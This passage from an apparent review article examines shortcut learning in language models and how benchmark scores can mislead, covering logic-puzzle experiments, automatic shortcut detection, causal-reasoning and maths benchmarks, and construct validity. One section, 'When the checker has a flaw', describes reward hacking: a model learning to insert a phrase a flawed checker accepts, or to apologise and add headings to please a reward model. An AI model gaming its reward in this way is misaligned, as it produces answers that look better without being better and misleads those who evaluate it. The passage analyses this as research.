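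Adding a partner for each puzzle also doubles the training data, which could explain the gains by itself. To test this, Vompa and Tammet halved the number of original puzzles before adding the pairs. Over three training runs, average accuracy on short labels-first puzzles was still 85.1%, compared with 76.9% for networks trained on the same number of unpaired puzzles. The difference varied a lot between runs, so its exact size is uncertain.

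The pairs also helped with written proofs, adding about four points on the same puzzles. The most common error in the proofs had been deriving a fact that didn't follow from the rules, and the pairs reduced it. Writing out the steps had evidently not been enough to keep the networks from taking shortcuts within them.

### More layers, and longer proofs

Vompa and Tammet then made the networks deeper, keeping the paired puzzles and the training on written steps. The table shows accuracy on labels-first puzzles with up to 30 adjectives.

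| Layers | Up to 6 steps, direct answer | Up to 6 steps, written proof | 7 to 12 steps, direct answer | 7 to 12 steps, written proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7% | 97.4% | 62.7% | 87.1% |
| 16 | 96.6% | 98.7% | 60.3% | 83.5% |
| 48 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 76.2% | 93.9% |
| 128 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 98.3% |

On proofs no longer than those in training, the deeper networks' direct answers were as accurate as written proofs. Extra layers helped only when combined with training on the written steps. Without that training, networks with 16 and 32 layers did worse than one with eight. Training the eight-layer network for four times as long hardly helped.

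The new networks did much better than BERT did on puzzles of another kind, so BERT's failure was not an unavoidable result of learning from examples. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing shortcuts, because the new networks also learned from written proofs and received a tag marking each word as part of a fact, a condition or a conclusion.

Writing out the steps still helped on puzzles that needed longer proofs, but it did not always lead to the right answer. On puzzles with up to 60 adjectives and proofs of 7 to 12 steps, the deepest network got 78.0% right when it answered directly and 83.0% when it wrote out a proof. A perfectly general method would work on these puzzles too, so the networks had learned something reliable mainly on puzzles like those in training. Vompa and Tammet do not claim that their results carry over to ordinary language.

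### Looking for shortcuts automatically

If remedies need a list of shortcuts, a computer might help to write it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe a procedure that proposes shortcuts and then tests whether a model uses them. It has three steps before any repair:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation". It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any example.
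2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.
3. For each remaining pattern, a language model edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the classifier was using the pattern.

The last step identifies which correlations in the data a model uses as shortcuts. On MultiNLI, the procedure selected ten patterns, including word overlap, negation and hypothesis length. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. Neither model used the pattern in which the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no", even though the odds of contradiction were ten times as high when it was present.

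Ravuru and Srivastava used the confirmed patterns in several existing methods for reducing bias. In one method, called a product of experts, a small model learns to predict the label from those patterns alone. The main model trains in combination with the small one, so it gains little by learning the same patterns. The best version raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's by about four points from 74.5%. BERT was still far from reliable, since guessing would score 50%.

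Group training worked better on a second task, identifying toxic online comments. Comments that mention certain identities, such as a religion, are more often toxic in the data, so a classifier may treat the mention as a sign of toxicity. For each of eight identities, the researchers measured accuracy separately on the toxic and non-toxic comments that mention it, and they reported the lowest accuracy among these 16 groups.

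The most successful method on this task, deep feature reweighting, retrains only the network's last layer, using groups of equal size. It relies on the earlier layers already having useful features. With groups based on the patterns the procedure had found, BERT's accuracy on its worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% with human-labelled groups, so the automatically found patterns were a good substitute for human labels here.

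No method was best on both tasks. Retraining the last layer did not help on the inference task, and the product of experts reached only 66.0% on the worst group of comments. Another method trains a model once and then gives extra weight to the examples it got wrong, so the groups don't have to be named. Ravuru and Srivastava could not use it on the comments, because BERT got only about 3% of them wrong. Extra weight can also fail when a large network memorises the rare examples, as Sagawa and colleagues found with images.

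The procedure can find only shortcuts that someone could write as a short program. It will miss many that depend on topic, style or meaning, such as treating formal language as a sign of a good review. The edits are also imperfect, because removing one pattern usually changes something else in the sentence. Automatic search therefore lengthens the list of known shortcuts but can't show that the list is complete.

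### Two worlds that produce the same data

Two different worlds can produce exactly the same training data and then diverge when conditions change. Statisticians would say that the data do not identify which world the learner is in. This is the strongest objection to the idea that a better algorithm could learn from the data alone which features to trust.

Suppose a program has to classify film reviews in a language it doesn't know, and it can check each review only for the words "blick" and "dax". In one world, "blick" means "good" and "dax" is the name of a director whose recent films have been popular. In the other world, the meanings are the other way round. In both worlds, 100 training reviews look like this:

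| Words in the review | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 32 | 2 |
| "Blick" only | 8 | 8 |
| "Dax" only | 8 | 8 |
| Neither | 2 | 32 |

Each word appears in 80% of the positive reviews and 20% of the negative ones. The many exceptions don't help distinguish the words, because they are equally common for both. A million reviews would give more precise estimates of the same percentages.

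Suppose the director makes a series of bad films. The director's name now appears in 20% of positive reviews and 80% of negative ones, while the word for "good" is as common in each as before. The table shows the accuracy of three rules on the new reviews.

| Rule | If "blick" means "good" | If "dax" means "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive if "blick" appears | 80% | 20% |
| Positive if "dax" appears | 20% | 80% |
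| Guess | 50% | 50% |

Every other rule based on these two words also averages 50% across the two worlds. When a new review contains both words or neither, it is equally likely to be positive or negative. When it contains only one, a rule that gains accuracy in one world loses the same amount in the other. No learning algorithm can average more than 50%, however large the network or the dataset, because it receives the same input in both worlds.

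Schwartz and Stanovsky's example poses a similar problem on a smaller scale, because a model could fit its four phrases either by learning the words or by memorising the pairs.

The argument rules out a guarantee for every possible world. A learner may still choose correctly in the actual one, and the argument doesn't show that most correlations in language are this ambiguous. A program that could read the whole review would find other clues, perhaps "directed by" before "Dax". If the full text settles the label and the training data cover every relevant combination of features, the data determine the right rule. Real data never cover every combination, so the learner needs some other basis for choosing between the rules that fit.

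Three kinds of information can break the tie between "blick" and "dax":

- **Several environments.** Suppose reviews from another year mention "dax" equally often in praise and in criticism, while "blick" remains a sign of praise. A program that looks for a relationship that holds in both years will choose "blick".
- **Interventions.** Someone can replace "dax" with another name and ask a speaker of the language whether the review is still positive. Paired examples provide information of this kind.
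- **Domain knowledge.** A dictionary would settle the question without any more reviews.

Having several environments isn't enough if the program doesn't distinguish between them. If it pools equal numbers of reviews from the two years, "dax" appears in 65% of the positive reviews and 35% of the negative ones. The word still helps predict the label on average, so ordinary training encourages the program to use it.

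### Does varied web text break the tie?

Pretraining text comes from a huge range of sources, but this variety may not supply all the environments a model needs, because pooling sources can create new correlations. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found this with chest X-rays in *When More is Less*. They trained image classifiers to detect diseases using data from one or two hospital datasets, then tested them on both. Adding the second dataset did not always help, even though it made the training data more like the test data.

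Instead, it lowered accuracy on the worst group in 43% of the combinations they tried, where each group was the images with or without the disease from one source. This was probably because diseases were more common in some datasets than in others. For instance, 6.8% of the images in one dataset were labeled with pneumonia, compared with 1.3% in another. In the pooled data, an image from the first source was therefore about five times as likely to have the label, and a network can detect from an image where it was taken.

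Compton and colleagues found 47 cases where adding a second source of images lowered accuracy for the worst group. In 37 of them, accuracy rose for the groups that a shortcut based on the hospital would get right and fell for the others. When they held the total number of images fixed, adding the second source did harm in 51% of cases. Making the disease equally common in both sources often helped, but not always.

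These are image classifiers, so the figures don't carry over to language models, but the mechanism could, since web pages also differ in style, subject and how often certain claims appear. Training a model to predict the next word encourages it to use clues about the source, because they improve its predictions.

Web text has an advantage over X-rays because it contains a great deal of domain knowledge, including dictionaries, explanations and arguments about what words mean. A model can learn from these that "dax" is a name. This is probably the main way pretraining helps with the tie, but the model may still not use that knowledge when a stronger correlation points to a different answer.

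### Tools and checked answers

Tools can do the part of a task where a model might otherwise take a shortcut. Vompa and Tammet describe research in which a language model translates a problem into formal logic and a separate program proves the answer. The program's proof doesn't depend on how many rules the problem has or how plausible the conclusion sounds. But the model can still take a shortcut in the translation, and the program will then correctly solve a mistranslated problem.

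A model that can run code can also intervene, by changing one line and seeing what happens. This helps in programming or arithmetic, where the result settles the question, but not much in deciding whether a reviewer was being sarcastic.

In reinforcement learning with checked answers, the model tries many problems, a checker marks its answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This discourages a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on some of the problems, so even a perfect checker may not lead training to favor the intended method over the shortcut.

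Vompa and Tammet tested this remedy on SimpleLogic. They took one of their better networks and trained it further on rules-first puzzles, using a standard method called GRPO. In some runs they rewarded only a correct final answer, and in others they also gave a small reward or penalty for each correct or incorrect step. Neither version meaningfully improved the network's performance on other kinds of puzzles. A newer method, FlowRL, made the network worse on longer proofs because the network more often missed conclusions it should have drawn.

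This is weak evidence about large reasoning models, since the network was tiny and had already learned to solve most short puzzles. In the same paper, Qwen3, a general language model with about 30 billion weights, scored above 90% on both rules-first and labels-first puzzles of up to six steps when it wrote out its reasoning. When it had to answer immediately, its accuracy on labels-first puzzles fell to about chance for proofs of two or more steps. Such models were trained partly with reinforcement learning, but the comparison can't show how much of their success came from it.

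### When the checker has a flaw

A flawed answer checker can create a shortcut that wasn't in the training problems. Suppose a model solves 60% of its training problems, and the checker accepts any answer that contains the phrase "as verified above". If only one answer in a thousand contained the phrase, the flaw would hardly matter in a fixed dataset. But in reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers. Answers with the phrase always earn the reward, while other answers earn it 60% of the time, so training will make the phrase more common until the model uses it constantly.

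Flaws of this kind are most likely where no program can check the answer. In those cases, developers often use a reward model, which learns from people's preferences to score answers. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first two steps of their procedure to RewardBench 2, a set of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models. In the safety questions, an apologetic refusal perfectly predicted which answer was preferred. In the maths questions, a teacherly opening predicted the preferred answer better than correctness did, and in many factual questions, headings revealed which answer was preferred.

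The study did not test whether any reward model uses these clues. But a reward model that did would score well on the benchmark, and a language model trained to maximise that reward model's scores could learn to apologise and add headings instead of giving better answers. In the questions about following precise instructions, however, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical test.

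An exact checker can also reward bad reasoning if it checks only the final answer. A SimpleLogic query is either provable or not, so a guess is right half the time, and training then reinforces any faulty steps that led to it. Vompa and Tammet suggest this as a reason GRPO did not help their network. Checking each step should reduce the problem, but it did not improve the results in their experiment. For most questions in ordinary language, no existing program can check each step.

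## How much of a benchmark score can shortcuts earn?

On some current benchmarks, shortcuts could earn most of the score, but it is much harder to show that a particular model earned its score that way. Researchers have three main ways to investigate. They can hide part of each item and see how well a model still does, or train a very simple program to predict the answers. Both methods show how much a shortcut could earn. Researchers can also alter the items and see whether the model's answers change as they should, which comes closer to showing what the model does.

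### Multiple choice without the question

Researchers have run a similar experiment to the hypothesis-only tests on SNLI by showing models the options of a multiple-choice question but not the question itself. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models this way, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. It used 1,000 questions each from ARC (school science), MMLU (57 college subjects) and Super GPQA (graduate subjects). Every model scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where guessing among four options gives about 25%.

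Each model answered once immediately and once after reasoning step by step. With the full question, reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark (the paper's introduction gives 27). With only the options, it did so in 15. Letting GPT-5 Mini reason longer raised its options-only score only slightly. Reasoning therefore helps models answer questions more than it helps them exploit the options.

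The most worrying results came from Super GPQA. When GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R answered immediately, they did almost as well without the question as with it, so clues in the options could account for most of their scores. Seeing the question helped noticeably more when they reasoned first.

To find out how models answer without seeing the question, Balepur and colleagues read 180 reasoning traces from three models on ARC. Some strategies were crude, as when one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. But models also recalled relevant facts, ruled out options that were false in themselves (spiders don't eat grass) and guessed at the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time if it then chose the right option, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

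This evidence relies on the traces, but a model can write steps that have little to do with its answer. In one of several checks, Balepur and colleagues planted oddities such as a duplicate option, and the models always either mentioned the change or switched their answer. The researchers still treat the traces as "soft evidence". A model may also have seen some of the questions in training. None of its guesses at the questions repeated one word for word, but a vague memory of a question would be enough to produce a close paraphrase.

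*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, uses the same idea to separate shortcuts from reasonable inference. Suppose a model sees only the options, which are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. It might choose the soda can as the only drink. Or it might realise that the other three are hard to dispose of, infer that the question is about recycling, and choose the can for that reason. The audit counts an item as having a shortcut only if models choose the right option without seeing the question and fail to infer the question.

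On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the items from the options alone, but only 6% counted as having a shortcut, probably because many of the options are plainly true or false without the question. The share with a shortcut was 12% for MMLU and 31% for HellaSwag. These figures are rough, because a language model judges whether the guessed question matches the real one, and it agreed with human judges 82% of the time.

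The audit also compared ten models' scores on items with and without shortcuts when the models could see the question. Across the 12 benchmarks, they averaged 73% on items with shortcuts and 77% on the others. If shortcuts in the options raised scores substantially, we would expect higher scores on the items with shortcuts, unless those items were also harder.

### What does 45% without the question mean?

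Suppose a model scores 90% on a test with four options per question, and 45% when it sees only the options. We can't conclude from this that half of its 90% score comes from shortcuts.

Lucky guesses account for much of the 45%. Suppose the options give away the answer to a share k of the questions, and the model guesses on the rest. Then

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.45,

which makes k about 0.27. The options give away about 27 answers in 100, not 45. The model may get some of those 27 by working out the question. If it does so for 20 of them, crude clues explain only about seven.

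Even for those seven, the experiment shows only what the model can do without the question. When the question is there, the model may answer by reading it, in which case none of its 90% comes from shortcuts.

Out of 100 questions, the model gets 45 right when it sees only the options and 90 right when it also sees the question, so it must get between 35 and 45 right both times. At least 45 of its 90 correct answers are therefore to questions it got wrong when it saw only the options.

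But shortcuts could earn more than 45. A clue might rule out only two of the four options, so the model would still often choose wrongly without the question. Other clues involve the question, for instance if the right option tends to repeat its words. The options-only test misses those clues, just as a hypothesis-only test misses word overlap between premise and hypothesis. The two scores are consistent with shortcuts earning anything from nothing to more than half.

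Changing an option can show which clue a model used. Balepur and colleagues describe an ARC question about which object best demonstrates a reaction that releases heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only object not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model chose the glass bottle. The clue was clearly responsible for the model's first answer, but this result applies only to the version without the question.

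Researchers disagree about how seriously to take options-only scores. According to Balepur and colleagues, Chandak and others (2025) treat high options-only scores as evidence that a benchmark is flawed. Balepur and colleagues think one must first ask how the model succeeded. Asking models to write their own answers would avoid the dispute, because there would be no options to exploit. But a person or another model would then have to judge whether an answer worded differently from the reference answer is correct, which can introduce scoring errors.

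### Predicting answers from single words

A high score from a simple predictor is stronger evidence of a clue than one from a large model, because the simple predictor can't infer the missing question or recall facts. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained such predictors on 19 language-model benchmarks. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people. The benchmarks cover skills such as legal, moral, causal and spatial reasoning, and each uses the same set of answers for every item, such as "yes" and "no".

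Their predictor adds up a weight for each word or pair of words in the item. Some versions use measures of readability instead. To compare benchmarks with different numbers of answers, they report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy).

A kappa of 0 means the predictor does no better than chance, and 1 means it is always right. On a test with two equally common answers, a kappa of 0.2 corresponds to 60% accuracy and 0.6 to 80%.

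The best predictor had a kappa above 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks. Its kappa was above 0.6 on a legal test about corporate lobbying and on SpaceNLI, an inference test about where things are. A list of weighted words doesn't understand lobbying or space, so these benchmarks contain clues that a model could use to get a respectable score without understanding either.

But the predictors learned those clues from hundreds or thousands of labelled items in the same benchmark. A prompted language model may never have seen any of those items. It can use the clues only if it has learned them, perhaps from leaked test items or from training on similar tasks.

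Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore checked whether language models' errors were related to the same clues. They split each test into items the simple predictor got right and items it got wrong, much as Gururangan and colleagues had done with SNLI. They then compared the accuracy of 44 language models from 11 developers on the two groups across the nine benchmarks with detectable clues.

Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the items that the simple predictor got right, but the evidence was moderate at best. After correction for the number of comparisons, the p-values for these four developers were between 0.059 and 0.089, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Models from Google and several other developers showed little or no sign of a difference, though most of these developers had only two models in the study.

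Pacchiardi and colleagues call the result inconclusive because the predictable items might simply be easier, in which case a model with the intended skill would also do better on them. They doubt this explanation, since only some developers' models showed the pattern. But their other results suggest that the clues had a limited effect, because language models did about equally well on benchmarks with and without strong word clues.

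### A question generator with its own clues

One of the 19 benchmarks, CLADDER, tests reasoning about cause and effect. A program writes each question by choosing a story, a diagram of what causes what and a set of probabilities, then works out the answer using the formal theory of causation. The program can produce new questions on demand, so a model can't do well by memorising old ones. CLADDER was among the benchmarks where word clues worked least well.

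Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that the benchmark still contains strong clues to the answers. They generated 9,866 questions and trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. Its inputs included the first, second and last probabilities in the question, how they compared in size, and whether the text contained phrases such as "increase" or "less likely". The forest was right 87% of the time.

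Some of the clues are easy to see. Many questions about average effects give the probability of an outcome without and with the cause, then ask whether the cause makes the outcome more likely. Comparing the two numbers nearly always gives the answer. Collider bias is a misleading correlation that comes from how the cases were selected. In questions about it, the answer is always "no" if the question is whether one thing affects another and "yes" if the question is whether it does not.

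Clarke and colleagues think language models most likely score high because they learned such patterns from CLADDER questions in their training data. The published questions have been widely copied since 2023. But the results for different types of question don't fit this explanation very well.

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.6 Sol, immediate answer | GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
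| Average effect of a cause | 96.8% | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| Correlation | 90.4% | 65.6% | 93.2% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 73.1% | 69.7% |
| What would have happened otherwise | 48.6% | 72.2% | 93.4% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 84.4% | 93.5% |

A model that had learned the generator's clues should do best on collider bias questions, but GPT-5.6 Sol did worst on them when it reasoned. On questions about what would have happened otherwise, the forest did no better than chance, so its clues can't explain the model's 93.4%, though the model might use clues that the forest lacks. The forest's overall score still shows that a model can score 87% on this test without causal reasoning, and Clarke and colleagues sensibly recommend comparing language models with a simple predictor like the forest.

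Comparing the two probabilities is the correct way to answer the question if nothing influences both the cause and the outcome. It is a shortcut when such an influence exists and the model's answer doesn't account for it.

### Does fine-tuning teach the skill or the clues?

Clarke and colleagues also fine-tuned four open models that had probably not seen CLADDER before. The models initially scored between 52% and 64%, where chance is 50%. After training on 2,000 labelled questions, all four scored above 80%. After 16,000, all four scored above 94%, as high as the best commercial models.

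The researchers take this as a sign that the models learned superficial patterns, partly because a model with 3 billion weights improved about as fast as one with 32 billion. But a model that learned the right calculations would also improve with more examples. The test questions came from the same generator as the examples, so we can't tell from the scores which of the two the models learned.

CounterBench, a test from another source, can help. It contains similar questions about what would have happened otherwise, with abstract names for the variables. The table shows how each kind of model did on it.

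| Model | Accuracy on CounterBench (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 48.6% to 52.2% |
| Four open models before fine-tuning | 50.4% to 50.8% |
| The same models fine-tuned on 4,000 CLADDER questions | 59.2% to 71.5% |
| Random forest trained on CLADDER | 79.1% |

Doing well on both tests doesn't show that a model can reason about causes, because the tests must share some clues. The fine-tuned models transferred to new questions, which would normally count as evidence of a general skill, but the random forest transferred even better, and it can only compare a few numbers and check for certain phrases.

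The commercial models' results are hard to explain. Clarke and colleagues conclude that these models' success on CLADDER does not generalise. But if the models had learned the same clues as the forest, they should have done better than chance on CounterBench, as the forest did. The researchers acknowledge that the commercial models don't seem to rely on the same combination of clues. When a model scores above 90% on CLADDER but exactly at chance on the similar CounterBench, the wording and marking of CounterBench's questions are also worth checking.

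### Changing the names and numbers

The best-known study of altered items is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It used GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The study turned 100 of the test problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 new versions of the 100-problem test. A model that solves the problems by understanding them should do about as well on the new versions as on the original.

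Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For 21 of the models, the score on the original problems was towards the high end of their scores on the new versions. The drop was negligible for some models, such as GPT-4o. Scores also varied between versions, and Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores across the 50 versions were more than 12 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that leaked test problems may have inflated the original scores, and that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

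The variation between versions is weak evidence for this. Suppose a model has an 85% chance of solving any problem. Its score on 100 problems would then have a standard deviation of

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) = 0.036,

or 3.6 percentage points. The best and worst of 50 such scores would typically be about 16 points apart by luck alone. The expected gap is smaller if a model always solves some problems and never solves others. A wide gap therefore shows that a model makes mistakes, but not that shortcuts cause them.

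The drop in average scores is better evidence, but it also depends on only 100 original problems. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the original models again, all open and with fewer than 30 billion weights. For each model, they estimated

ln(P(right) / P(wrong)) = aᵢ + b × v,

where aᵢ reflects how easy template i is for the model, and v is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version. If b is negative, the model does worse on new versions of the same problem. To see how much b depends on which problems are in the test, they repeated the calculation 2,000 times with templates drawn at random from the 100.

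Only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. Adjusting for the size of the numbers made the change no longer significant for four of the eight. A model that makes a mistake when multiplying large numbers is weak at arithmetic, which is different from having memorised the original problem.

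The explanation varied among the remaining cases. The drop disappeared for one small model, Phi-2, when the model wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that arithmetic was the problem. For two others, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than reliance on patterns from training.

This weakens the original conclusion but doesn't refute it. With only 100 original problems, the test could easily miss a real drop of a few points, so a non-significant result doesn't show that there was no drop. Eight of the 20 models had significant results, when about one would be expected by chance if no model's performance had changed. Neither study covers current reasoning models.

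### Adding what doesn't matter

Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave each problem an extra sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

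Accuracy fell for every model, and by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem that lacked the extra sentence did not generally restore its score. The reanalysis by Długosz and colleagues doesn't cover this experiment.

The results on problems with irrelevant numbers suggest a shortcut much more strongly than the results on problems with new numbers do. In ordinary school problems, almost every number is needed, so a model can learn to turn each one into an operation. That rule works on GSM8K but fails when a problem includes an irrelevant number. These results are for models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how often newer models make this mistake.

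### Removing what does matter

Researchers can also remove information that a correct method needs. If a model still answers correctly, it must be using some other method. Clarke and colleagues tested five recent commercial models on CLADDER this way. When they removed the background conditions and the description of what causes what, accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, even though the questions, strictly speaking, no longer had a single correct answer.

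A person might also do well on these questions by making the most natural assumption about the missing diagram. As with hidden multiple-choice questions, a model that sensibly infers missing information isn't necessarily using a shortcut.

Clarke and colleagues removed the first probability, the second, or all of them from the questions. The models should then have been right half the time, but they still scored 11 to 21 points above that. They could have used clues from the generator, or everyday knowledge about which things in the story cause which. Either way, part of their score on the complete questions may not depend on the calculation the test is supposed to measure.

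Removing trivial words greatly changed how often the model answered some questions correctly. Clarke and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 the same question 100 times, and it was right every time. After they deleted "hard" from "hard-working", it was almost always wrong. On a nearly identical question about different things, it was right only 8% of the time, and deleting any of several unimportant words raised this to almost 100%. A model that carried out the calculation reliably would not behave like this, but the result doesn't identify a shortcut, because a model that is merely unreliable could do the same.

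### Memorised items, wrong answers and faulty marking

Shortcuts are only one reason a score can be misleading. Another is contamination, where test items or close copies of them were in the training data. Memorising an item does not help a model with new ones, whereas a shortcut also works on new items from the same source. The answer key may also be wrong, or the marking may reject correct answers.

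| Problem | Usual effect on the score | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Raises it where the clue is right, lowers it where the clue misleads | Change or remove the clue |
| Contamination | Raises it | Write new items of the same kind |
| Wrong or ambiguous answer key | Lowers it for a model that knows the subject | Have experts answer the items |
| Faulty marking | Raises or lowers it | Read the answers, including rejected ones |

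Results on CLADDER show why it matters to separate memorising questions from learning the generator's patterns. GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% on newly generated questions and between 94.1% and 95.2% on four published sets. If it had memorised the published questions, it should have done better on them. But this comparison can't rule out that it learned the generator's patterns, because the new questions contain them too.

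The *BenchMarker* audit checked for contamination by searching the web for each item together with its answer. It found 47% of the TruthfulQA items and 45% of the MMLU items online. On MMLU, ten models averaged 85% on the items it found and 75% on the rest. Across all 12 benchmarks, the average difference was only about two points, and on several the models did worse on the items found online. A web search can't reliably show what a model has memorised, and this search agreed with human searchers only 71% of the time.

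Badly written items had a larger effect, and they lowered scores. Balepur and colleagues checked each item against 19 rules that teachers use for writing multiple-choice questions, such as having exactly one right answer. On average, models scored 75% on items that broke two or more rules and 84% on the others. Removing the flawed items also shifted some of the ten models by up to two places in the ranking, whereas removing items with shortcuts or contamination left the ranking unchanged.

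Making a benchmark harder can also add questions with more than one correct option. MMLU-Pro is a revision of MMLU with extra options that were written by language models and meant to be wrong. The average score fell from 79% on MMLU to 63% on MMLU-Pro, but the audit estimated that the share of questions with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. In one question about how an element's atomic number changes, the official answer is "zero", and "does not change" is marked wrong. The two options mean the same thing, so knowing the physics isn't enough to pick the one marked correct.

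Errors in the answer key also limit the score a model can earn by answering correctly. If the key is wrong on 10% of the items, a model that always gives the correct answer will score 90%. A model that scores 97% must match many of the key's errors, perhaps because it has seen the key or learned the habits of the people who wrote it.

Marking answers with a program causes similar problems. In the GSM8K experiments, Długosz and colleagues used a program that looked for the phrase "The final answer is" and, if it was missing, took the last number in the response. If a model wrote "Oliver has 190 kiwis, including 5 small ones", the program would record the answer as 5. When they asked Llama 3 8B to lay out its solutions in an unfamiliar format, it often returned nothing, and its accuracy fell sharply. A low score of that kind is weak evidence that the model can't do the arithmetic.

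## What does a high benchmark score show about reasoning?

A high score is strong evidence of reasoning if a model almost certainly couldn't have achieved it through shortcuts. Models could use shortcuts to score well on many ordinary benchmarks, so high scores on those are weak evidence. But shortcuts are a poor explanation for a correct proof of something nobody had proved before, and AI models have recently produced such proofs.

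People disagree about what counts as reasoning. Fodor takes it to mean a method that represents a problem's structure and applies definite operations to it, and so still works when the wording, numbers or context change. He argues that benchmark scores don't show that language models have such a method.

### Fodor's argument

Fodor starts from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. Researchers get publications and media attention for record scores, so they choose network designs, training data and settings that raise scores. He compares this to coaching for an IQ test, which raises a person's score but makes it a worse guide to how they will do on other tasks. In one study he cites, fine-tuning models on practice questions from question-answering and reading benchmarks doubled their performance, but training on some benchmarks lowered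 performance on others.

Fodor adds that few benchmark authors check whether a good score predicts good performance anywhere else. They often assume that a task which takes intelligence for a person must also take it for a machine. This is risky, since a chess program can beat nearly everyone and be unable to do anything else. Mitchell warns in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* that a model's test score may not predict real-world performance in the way a person's does. Fodor also reports interviews with 19 people who had used benchmarks to make decisions about language models. Most of them doubted that the scores were relevant to real tasks.

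Fodor also cites results from altered test items. Irrelevant numbers in school maths problems misled models. On questions about what a person wrongly believes, GPT-4 scored zero on two of five versions and nearly 100% on slightly different ones.

Reasoning models don't change his mind. He believes they generate many possible chains of steps and use heuristics learned in training to pick the most plausible one. If so, they could imitate the steps in their training data without learning the structure of a problem. He also cites an experiment in which researchers inserted a mistake near the start of a model's written reasoning. On seven of eight tasks, the model still gave the same answer more than 60% of the time, which suggests it hadn't relied on the steps.

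If developers target benchmarks and rarely validate them, and if models fail on small variations, then a high score alone doesn't establish a general ability to reason. Fodor also concludes that models lack robust reasoning, but his premises support this less well. For reasoning models, that conclusion depends on his account of how they work. He was writing in February 2025, and said these models were too recent for anyone to have published a significant evaluation of them.

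His main objection is that nothing in their training ensures that they learn the structure of a problem. But small networks trained by gradient descent sometimes learn the general rule for modular addition, even though nothing in their training ensures it either. The results of inserting mistakes also have another possible explanation, which is that a model might notice a mistake and correct it.

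### Does a reasoning test measure reasoning?

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how benchmark authors address construct validity. A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 papers from leading conferences, each of which introduced a benchmark for language models or substantially changed an existing one.

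| What the papers' authors did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability or quality they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results | 16.0% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were contested, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These findings support Fodor's claim that authors rarely validate the link between their benchmark and other tasks. They don't show that most benchmarks are invalid, because a test can be valid even if its authors never checked. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately.

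Whether a benchmark score is valid evidence depends on the claim it is used to support. GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths questions, was introduced as a way to study "informal reasoning". Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on such questions, but they want a clearer case before anyone treats the score as a measure of logical reasoning. Some of the questions' difficulty comes from reading comprehension and arithmetic. A score of 95% could therefore be good evidence that a model can do school maths without being good evidence that it can reason about a contract.

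A good exam for people can also be a misleading test for models. In AIME, a maths competition that doesn't allow calculators, the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues point out that success on these problems wouldn't predict success with larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

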